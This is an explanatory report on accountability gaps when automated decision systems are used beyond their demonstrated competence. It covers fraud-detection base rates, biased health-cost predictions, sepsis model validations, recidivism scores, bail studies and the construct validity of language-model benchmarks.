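# Accountability when automated decision systems are used beyond their demonstrated competence

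## What is an automated decision system, and what does accountability for one require?

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or that supplies a score, finding or recommendation used to make one. Public agencies use such systems to look for benefit fraud, set levels of care, screen medical claims and prepare the papers that an official reads before deciding. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that the British government has used at least fifty-five, including one that predicts which social tenants will fall behind with the rent and another that helps decide which prison a convicted person goes to. The agency is the public body in whose name the decision is made. A private company, the vendor, often builds, sells or runs the software.

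When nobody has shown that an automated decision system makes a particular judgement well, there is often also nobody who has to explain or correct its wrong decisions.

Automated decision systems vary widely in how much of the decision the software makes. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards include programs that summarise information for an official, recommend a single outcome, carry out an outcome unless somebody overrides it, or reach and execute the decision alone. Programs that only summarise are included because an official who reads only the summary bases the decision on whatever the software kept in. An agency's software can therefore still count as an automated decision system when a person signs the decision.

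### Rules, predictive models and language models

The oldest systems consist of fixed rules. Programmers translate the law on a public benefit into instructions, such as "if income is below this figure and the household has this many members, grant this amount." The Texas eligibility platform TIERS works this way, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a "hand-coded" system.

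A predictive model gets its rule from past cases. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The score comes from logistic regression, a statistical formula that weights each recorded fact based on how it correlated with outcomes in the county's past child-welfare records. An auditor can read those weights. With more complicated models, such as deep neural networks, even experts cannot follow the learned rule, so they have to test it by feeding in cases and checking the outputs.

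Language models are the newest of these systems. A company trains one on general text, and an agency then adapts it to a job, often just by giving it instructions. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews for the civil servants who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the tool went into general use in April 2026. An agent is a language model that can use other software to take a series of steps by itself. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines, so that it can fetch what it needs from state databases.

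These problems can arise without machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, trace the failures of the American benefit platforms mostly to rules that programmers had coded wrongly or that distorted the policy. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which is easy to understand but may exclude women on maternity leave. When thousands of such rules interact, a person cannot keep them all in mind. *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) describes how Australia's "robo-debt" scheme compared tax records with the income that people had reported to the benefits service, and wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people. Somebody has to check how a system affects people in practice,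 whether it uses simple rules or a neural network.

### What a claim of competence has to state

New York City put a chatbot, MyCity, online to help business owners with local regulation. Its answers included the false claim that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this to the city's reliance on a model built by outsiders, without enough testing for this task. The model had real general abilities, but nobody had shown that they extended to New York employment law.

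A competence claim is a statement that a system does a given task, for given people, under given conditions, to a stated standard and in comparison with a stated alternative. The system's demonstrated competence is the part of that claim supported by tests, which may be much less than the whole. If a vendor tells a benefit agency only that its software is "90% accurate at detecting fraud", the vendor has left out almost everything an official would need to know, including which people and conditions the figure applies to and how the software compares with the alternative.

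Detecting fraud is a different task from detecting overpayments, because fraud involves intent, whereas an overpayment may come from a misread form or the agency's own mistake. If the vendor developed the software on records of overpayments, the 90% figure may describe how well it finds overpaid people, many of whom did nothing dishonest.

The people the software is used on may also differ from those it was tested on. For example, the vendor may have tested it on claimants whom investigators already suspected, while the agency plans to run it on everyone. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If a group makes up 2% of claimants and the software does no better than a coin toss for them, overall accuracy drops by less than one percentage point.

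The conditions of use include the state of the files, the time staff have, and what happens after the tool flags a case, which might be a stopped payment or only a letter asking for a payslip. Results can change when a tool is used outside its trial. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, found higher error rates in later spot checks of the Home Office's summaries than in the pilot.

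"Accurate" usually means the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. If one claimant in a hundred commits fraud, a program that never flags anybody is 99% accurate, which is more accurate than the vendor's product. For the asylum tool, Illingworth reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked (about 22%) failed, but the Home Office has not published the marking form, so an outsider cannot tell how bad a summary had to be to fail.

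Finally, the agency should compare the system with its existing way of finding fraud, such as caseworkers' referrals, random audits or tip-offs. The vendor's figure is of little use until the agency knows how well that method works on the same files.

A usable version of the claim would be longer, for example: "Among all current recipients of housing benefit in the county, the software identifies 90% of those who deliberately concealed income and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, using the records that caseworkers hold on the first of the month. Caseworkers' own referrals identify 60% and wrongly flag 3%." The figures are invented, but a tester could try to prove this version false, which isn't possible with the vendor's version.

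### How most of the flags can be wrong

The 90% and 5% in that sentence are separate quantities, and much confusion about fraud detection comes from treating them as one. Suppose the agency runs the software on all of its 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom commit fraud.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Did not commit fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
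| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

A false positive is an innocent person the system flags, and a false negative is a guilty person it misses. Here there are 4,950 false positives and 100 false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of guilty people the system flags, which is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of innocent people it does not flag, which is 94,050 out of 99,000, or 95%.

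Neither figure gives the probability that matters to someone who has just received a letter, which is the probability that a flagged person is guilty. This is called the positive predictive value. Here it is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%, so the list contains eleven innocent people for every two guilty ones.

The reason is the base rate, the share of claimants who commit fraud in the first place. Five per cent of a very large innocent group is a bigger number than ninety per cent of a small guilty one. If *p* is the base rate, then

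positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If the base rate were 10%, as a vendor might find by testing only on suspicious files, two out of three flags from the same software would be correct. For nine in ten flags to be correct among all 100,000 people, the software could wrongly flag no more than 100 of the 99,000 who are innocent, which means a specificity of about 99.9%.

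Whether 15% is a poor result depends on what the agency does with the list. A random audit would turn up fraud in one file out of a hundred, so an investigator who starts with the flagged files finds about fifteen times as much fraud for the same effort. If the agency instead stops the payments of everyone on the list, it cuts off 4,950 innocent people along with 900 guilty ones. The software could have demonstrated competence for choosing which files to open first without having demonstrated any for deciding whose payments to stop.

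### Accountability as a relation

Writers on government use "accountability" for almost anything good that an official might do. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European institutions, Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

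The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies). Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are still good at getting people redress. A forum's power to block or amend a decision also counts as a possible consequence.

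When a woman's benefit stops after software flags her case, the actor that must account for the decision is the agency. Bovens points out that a court can call an organisation to account as a whole, without first working out which individuals did what. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) applies his scheme to public-sector algorithms and places responsibility with the people who provide, buy and use them, not with the software. She adds that when software informs a human decision, a proper account covers both how the software arrived at its output and what the official then did with it.

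The woman's complaint can fail in three ways. First, she may lack information, because the agency cannot say why the software flagged her or never mentioned that software was involved. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when AI has summarised their case, and Illingworth notes that claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary made from it. Second, there may be no body able to judge her complaint, because she has no right of appeal or because the tribunal cannot assess a statistical model. Third, a body may find fault without any consequence following. Britain's borders inspector had already called the effectiveness and reliability of one asylum tool "varied", and may now inspect further, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office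 replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it monitors the tools. According to Bovens, most inspectorates have few enforcement powers and depend on ministers and parliaments to act on their findings.

An accountability gap exists when the relation breaks down because information, a body able to judge, or a consequence is missing. Busuioc divides the process into information, explanation and consequences. The forum should be listed separately, because even the fullest explanation doesn't help the woman if nobody can hear her case against it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that better standards or more effort cannot close some gaps until the arrangement of people, systems and institutions changes.

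Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, adds the condition that the parties agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard. Accountability is a way of checking conduct against a standard, so the standard has to come from elsewhere. A tribunal deciding whether an agency was right to rely on a flag needs to know what the software was supposed to be able to do, and it cannot measure the agency's conduct against a claim that the software is "90% accurate". Lechterman also cites the finding that the World Bank answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a vendor may satisfy every term of its contract with the agency, and the agency may satisfy its minister, while neither has to answer to the claimant.

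Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability. An agency that publishes its source code gives a forum material to examine, but publication alone does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Legal liability, the legal duty to pay or otherwise remedy harm, overlaps only partly with accountability. An agency can settle a lawsuit without explaining itself, and an ombudsman can extract an explanation and an apology where no court would award damages. Accountability also differs from moral blame. Lechterman reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person can be answerable for harm done by a subordinate, a pet or a machine without being at fault for it. So an agency can owe the woman an account even if every official behaved reasonably, and even if those who believe in a "responsibility gap" are right that no person can fairly be blamed for what some machines do.

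### Accurate without appeal, inaccurate with repair

A decision system can be accurate without being accountable. In one invented case, an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year with software that is right 99.9% of the time, and the law allows no appeal. A hundred people a year get a wrong decision they cannot challenge. Lechterman calls the absence of appeal and redress "a glaring source of injustice", and the low error rate does not change that for those hundred people. A defender could reply that human officials would have wronged far more people and that appeals are slow and expensive. Both claims may be true, and they may be good reasons to keep the software. The agency might even answer to an auditor for its overall error rate, which is accountability of a kind, though it gives no claimant a hearing. The lack of appeals also has a practical drawback, because appeals are one way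 an agency finds out that its accuracy has slipped from 99.9% to 97% after a change in the law.

In the other case, the software gets one decision in ten wrong. The agency sends each claimant the proposed decision with the evidence behind it. An independent reviewer corrects mistakes within a week and before any money stops, and can order the agency to fix their causes. Every element of Bovens's relation is present. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) counts the correction of a faulty process among the consequences that a forum may impose, alongside legal remedies. But the software is still inaccurate. Ten thousand people a year have to spot an error and contest it, or wait for the reviewer to do so, and those who cannot read the letter or are too ill to reply will fare worse than the rest. Bovens holds that one purpose of accountability is to make government learn, and if the error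 rate is the same in the tenth year as in the first, the agency has not learned much.

It also matters who finds the errors. If the agency's own staff catch and correct all of them, promptly and without telling anyone, claimants benefit, perhaps more than they would under the reviewer. But this is quality control rather than accountability, and it lasts only as long as the agency chooses to pay for it. If next year's budget cuts the checking team, no one outside the agency will know the team existed or have the power to restore it.

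## Why can a tested ability fail to carry over to real decisions about people?

Much of the debate about automated decision systems assumes that they work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call this the functionality assumption, and they find it among critics as often as among salespeople. Researchers who try to balance accuracy against fairness assume that the system has some accuracy to give up. Auditors of hiring software mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely whether the people it selects do the job well. Raji and colleagues think that the first thing to check is whether a product works. Society can weigh its benefits against its harms only if it does, and a product that doesn't work should not be on sale.

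That puts the burden in a sensible place, though it is a little too simple, since a system can work for one use and not for another. The fraud software was good enough to decide which files to open first, but not to stop anyone's payments.

To show that the assumption often fails, Raji and colleagues started with a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled with help from journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which a failure of the technology itself caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause, compared tags in meetings, and merged the tags into four families.

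| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data cannot support the judgement, or the right data do not exist | Software said to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | The makers choose unsuitable data, a poor design or a weak test, or leave out a safeguard | A voice-recognition check for cheating in English exams |
| Failures after deployment | Conditions of use differ from those the makers planned for | Las Vegas police running face searches on photographs too poor for the system |
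| Communication failures | Someone overstates what the product can do | Amazon promoting face recognition to police at lower confidence settings than it later said they should use |

The 283 cases can't show how common failure is. The researchers picked them because something had gone wrong, and nobody knows how many systems ran without trouble in the same years. The cases are better evidence of how systems fail.

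All four families of failure relate to competence claims. A communication failure is a false or misleading competence claim. With an impossible task, the vendor may believe the claim, but no test could support it. Most engineering failures leave a claim that was untrue or untested from the start. The exception is a missing safeguard, such as the lack of a working appeal, which affects what happens after an error, not how often errors occur. A failure after deployment usually means that someone stretched a claim beyond the conditions in which it held.

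In the exam case, an untested claim quickly became the basis for official decisions. In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain were paying others to sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, ran voice recognition over 58,459 tests, then classed 58% of them as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results and did not, at that stage, consult anyone who had it, but it began cancelling the visas of people with an "invalid" test. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%, which would mean about 340 to 10,200 false accusations among the roughly 33,900 invalid results. Of 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only some of them did so by disproving the cheating allegation.

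ETS's claim was based on hardly any testing. Cases are harder when a system has passed a test, sometimes a good one, but still misjudges people once an institution relies on it.

### When the score measures a stand-in

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one tool's inputs and scores together with what later happened to the patients, data that outsiders rarely get. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored in the top 3% went forward for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital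 asked their doctor to consider the programme.

The hospital wanted to find the people who most needed care, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, because insurance claims record costs and sick people generally cost more. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

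The difference arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

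Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a test or score measures what it is said to measure. The hospital tool had good accuracy but poor construct validity, and more testing would not have exposed the problem if the tests also used costs. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% ranked by the cost model and 26.7% of the top 3% ranked by a model of active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients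 and got the same result. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. That figure comes from past records, so it is evidence that the fault could be fixed, but it doesn't show whether hospitals now use a fixed version.

### When the system meets new patients

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic, which sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

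Researchers at the University of Michigan then carried out an external validation, which is a test on people or places not used to build the system, preferably run by someone other than its maker. They reviewed 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of its alarms were correct. Of the septic patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics from their doctors in time, and alarms are most useful for these patients.

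New patients don't account for the whole fall in accuracy. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed to the definition of sepsis in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened with tests or antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alarms that came after a clinician had acted. In Singh's view, Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. Part of the fall therefore came from using clinicians' recognition of sepsis as a stand-in for sepsis itself, but the Michigan figures don't show how large a part.

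Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

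Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each health system can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running unseen in the background. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outsiders largely confirmed the vendor's figure.

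The practical results were less even. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or send its nurses many more alerts. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The test itself also had a problem, because the new version was already sending alerts. A doctor who sees an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then counted as signs of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of sepsis, which is somewhat reassuring. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

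*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people deciding them. The researchers ran the second version of the model at nine hospitals in and around Boston for almost six months. The same scores gave an area under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. The choice of patients mattered even more. In about two thirds of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them low. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, the area under the curve was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, which is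 the more relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to use the model on its wards.

According to Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better second version.

### When the outcome is hard to predict

Sepsis is a process already under way in the patient's body, but many official decisions depend on a forecast of how someone's life will go over several years. Errors in those forecasts may come more from the difficulty of predicting such outcomes than from flaws in the model.

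*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, held to find out how well anyone could predict life outcomes. The data came from a study that had interviewed more than 4,000 American families at a child's birth and again when the child was one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave contestants thousands of facts about each family. For half of the families, they also gave six outcomes from when the child was fifteen, including the child's school marks, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. Contestants had to predict the same outcomes for other families, whose results the organisers withheld so that nobody could fit a model to them.

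The organisers scored 160 teams on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school marks and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark, a simple formula with four variables, did nearly as well. The size of the error depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the method it used.

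The teams used methods from the late 2010s, and newer ones might get more out of the same interviews. But when 160 teams make errors about the same families, it is more likely that the decisive facts were missing from the data or had not yet happened at the time of the interviews. The contest used one data set of a few thousand families, so it doesn't establish how accurate other forecasts can be. A tax or benefit agency may hold millions of records and may want to predict something nearer in time. The contest does show that detailed data and a modern method don't guarantee an accurate forecast, so a vendor who cites only those has not shown that its system works.

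### When a complicated tool adds little to a simple one

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with untrained volunteers recruited online, using the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The volunteers read a few lines about a defendant's age, sex and criminal history and guessed whether he or she would reoffend within two years. The majority guess was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

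Dressel and Farid also fitted a formula to two facts, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it too was right about 67% of the time. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, contrast those two facts with the 137 available to COMPAS, although the vendor has said that its reoffending score uses only six. They also report that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found complex models only slightly better than simple ones and kept the simple ones because people could understand them.

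COMPAS can still be useful, because a defendant's age and record carry a good deal of information. But any claim that it is competent needs a comparison with simpler methods. A court that buys the score gets roughly what a clerk could work out from those two facts, and it cannot fully inspect how the score was produced.

The finding about untrained people has held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same numbers. But Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each guess whether it was right, and judges rarely get such feedback. Without it, people fell further behind the algorithm. Algorithms also beat people on three other sets of records, and when both had more information about each defendant.

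### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use findings of this sort to make a general argument against what they call predictive optimization, in which an institution uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes software that applies benefit rules and programs that mark essays by imitating past examiners. They drew up a list of 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-welfare score and the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. The developers of such tools commonly promise accuracy, fairness and savings in staff time, and Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to those promises.

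1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may be right that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if she is leaving because she is moving to another city. A decision can also change the outcome, as when a high bail amount makes reoffending more likely.
2. The model may predict a stand-in. Allegheny County wants to know about child maltreatment. As Wang and colleagues set out in their summary of the eight tools, its model predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals to the county.
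3. The people may differ from those in the training data, and a large data set is no cure. The makers of one pretrial tool used 1.5 million cases from 300 places. In some of the courts that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's cut-offs led to too many people being held.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
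5. Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and no adjustment to the formula can equalise every kind of error at once.
6. People need a way to contest mistakes. Explaining decisions, opening up the data and paying reviewers uses up the savings that automation was supposed to bring.
7. People adapt to the score. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly" to send a message, and most defendants can guess which answer the court would like.

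The fifth objection rests on arithmetic. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in group A will reoffend but only 200 in group B. In each group, a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, the score flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In group B, it flags 120 correctly and 80 wrongly, which is 10% of the 800 who would not reoffend. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the score makes mistakes, a developer who equalizes the rate of false flags has to give up equality in at least one of the other two rates.

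Wang and colleagues argue that the repairs a vendor could offer for most of the seven objections would remove what made the tool attractive. To learn which students tutoring would help, the college has to run an experiment and wait for the results. To make a score contestable, an agency needs a simple model and a staff of reviewers. After such repairs, the institution no longer has a cheap, ready-made product that seems to take the politics out of a decision. Because the objections come from ordinary steps in building any such model, Wang and colleagues expect them to recur in new products. They would therefore shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who now have to show that a tool does harm, to its developers and the institutions that use it, who would have to answer each objection before anyone applies the tool to the public.

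In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that the problems cause it "to fail on its own terms". This claim is easier to defend because it depends only on whether the tools deliver what their sellers promise.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is uneven. Wang and colleagues test the seven objections on each of the eight tools and find some support for all 56 combinations, but in many of them the support comes from a similar tool or from their own reasoning. For Velogica, a life-insurance score, all seven objections rest on this indirect support. They also chose tools with plenty of documentation, and tools are often well documented because someone has complained about them. Eight much-criticised products can show that the objections are real, but not that they apply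 to every product.

The first objection is also disputed. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example was deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain but doesn't affect it. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a single real case of this kind. Whether a tool passes may depend on how narrowly one defines the decision, and bail, which Kleinberg and some of his co-authors later studied, illustrates why.

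### Human judges and the bail study

Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed tool may still be legitimate if every alternative is worse, including switching it off. The strongest reply to them builds on that concession. Without software, a judge alone would decide which defendants wait for trial in jail, and that decision also involves predicting the future. The judge works from the same arrest records, faces defendants who have rehearsed their answers, and seldom hears how a case turned out. Nobody has had to publish the judge's error rate. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary.

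Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done better. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) pooled 56 years of this research on mental-health practitioners. In the most rigorous studies, the formulas were 13% more accurate.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made the comparison for bail, using the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk and tested it on cases it had not seen. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, letting the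 model choose whom to jail cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The researchers found that violent crime would also fall, and that the gains did not require jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

Such figures are limited by a problem called selective labels, meaning that outcomes can be observed only when earlier decisions allowed them to happen. When a judge jails a young man, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. A model might release him because most young men with similar records did come back, but the judge may have jailed him for a reason that is not in the file, such as something he said at the hearing. If judges are good at noticing such things, the people they jail are riskier than their records suggest, and a model that releases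 them will do worse in a real court than in the simulation. A similar problem occurs in medicine, where Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned to treat asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital. They did return less often, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care.

The researchers' way round the problem depends on two facts about the New York courts. Cases are assigned to the judges on duty more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. Because assignment is random, the two see similar people. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and use the model to choose ten of them to jail. That brings the total jailed to 20, the same as under the strict judge, and the researchers can compare missed court dates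 without guessing. In the real data, the model's choices resulted in fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did. The stricter judges had drawn their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just jailing the next-riskiest people.

Comparing lenient and strict judges can test the model's recommendations to jail people whom a lenient judge released, but not its recommendations to release people whom even lenient judges would jail. The headline figures depend on both. For the second group, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones, which selective labels put in doubt. Under more pessimistic assumptions about the jailed defendants, the gain shrank but did not disappear. The comparison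 also works only if lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at assessing information that is not in the file.

The study gives good evidence that a model can rank defendants by flight risk better than these judges did, but weaker evidence about how much a court would gain from using it. It was a simulation, so no judge saw a score and no defendant was released because of one. The study also considers only the choice between jail and release. If those are the only options, bail is much like the umbrella example, because all that matters is what the defendant would do if released. Wang and colleagues would object that a court could also help people turn up, and a model that ranks defendants for jail can't help with that.

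Few agencies could repeat the exercise, because it needs officials who differ in strictness and cases assigned to them at random. A benefit office that sends every flagged file to one team and never opens the unflagged ones has no record of the fraud its software missed, or of how well its staff would have done without the software.

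## What do tests of language models show about their judgement in official work?

A bail model or a sepsis model does one job, so its makers can at least test it on that job. A language model can attempt almost any text task, and its makers publish scores in mathematics, programming or law long before an agency considers using it for disability claims.

The strongest models of late 2026 are very capable. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He found that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Progress has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and data analysis, and human judges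 compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2.

Suppose an agency wants a model to judge whether claimants are too ill to work, and the vendor cites high scores on medical and legal exams. The scores are a reason to try the model, since one that failed those exams would probably misread medical letters and regulations. But they don't measure how often the model would be wrong about a claim. Claimants' files have contradictory letters and missing pages, and the answer may depend on whether the claimant can repeat a movement all day, which no document in the file records.

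A score also depends on the software around the model. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 when it used the standard software from the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". An agency usually gets a model inside a vendor's software, with the vendor's instructions, so neither score necessarily applies to the system it buys.

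### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key. Its makers wanted to measure a broader ability, multi-step mathematical reasoning. A good score is evidence of that ability only if the benchmark has construct validity, which was also in question for the hospital tool that predicted costs.

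Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers support their claims about what their tests measure. They used keywords and a language model to cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, then divided those among 29 specialists, who kept 445. About 78% of these papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

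*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of psychologists' long-standing checks on test validity to language models. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give different results. Suppose two benchmarks are meant to test how well models judge whether an asylum seeker's story is credible. If they rank ten models in quite different orders, at least one of them is measuring something else. If both produce the same order as a spelling test, they may mostly be measuring each model's general ability.

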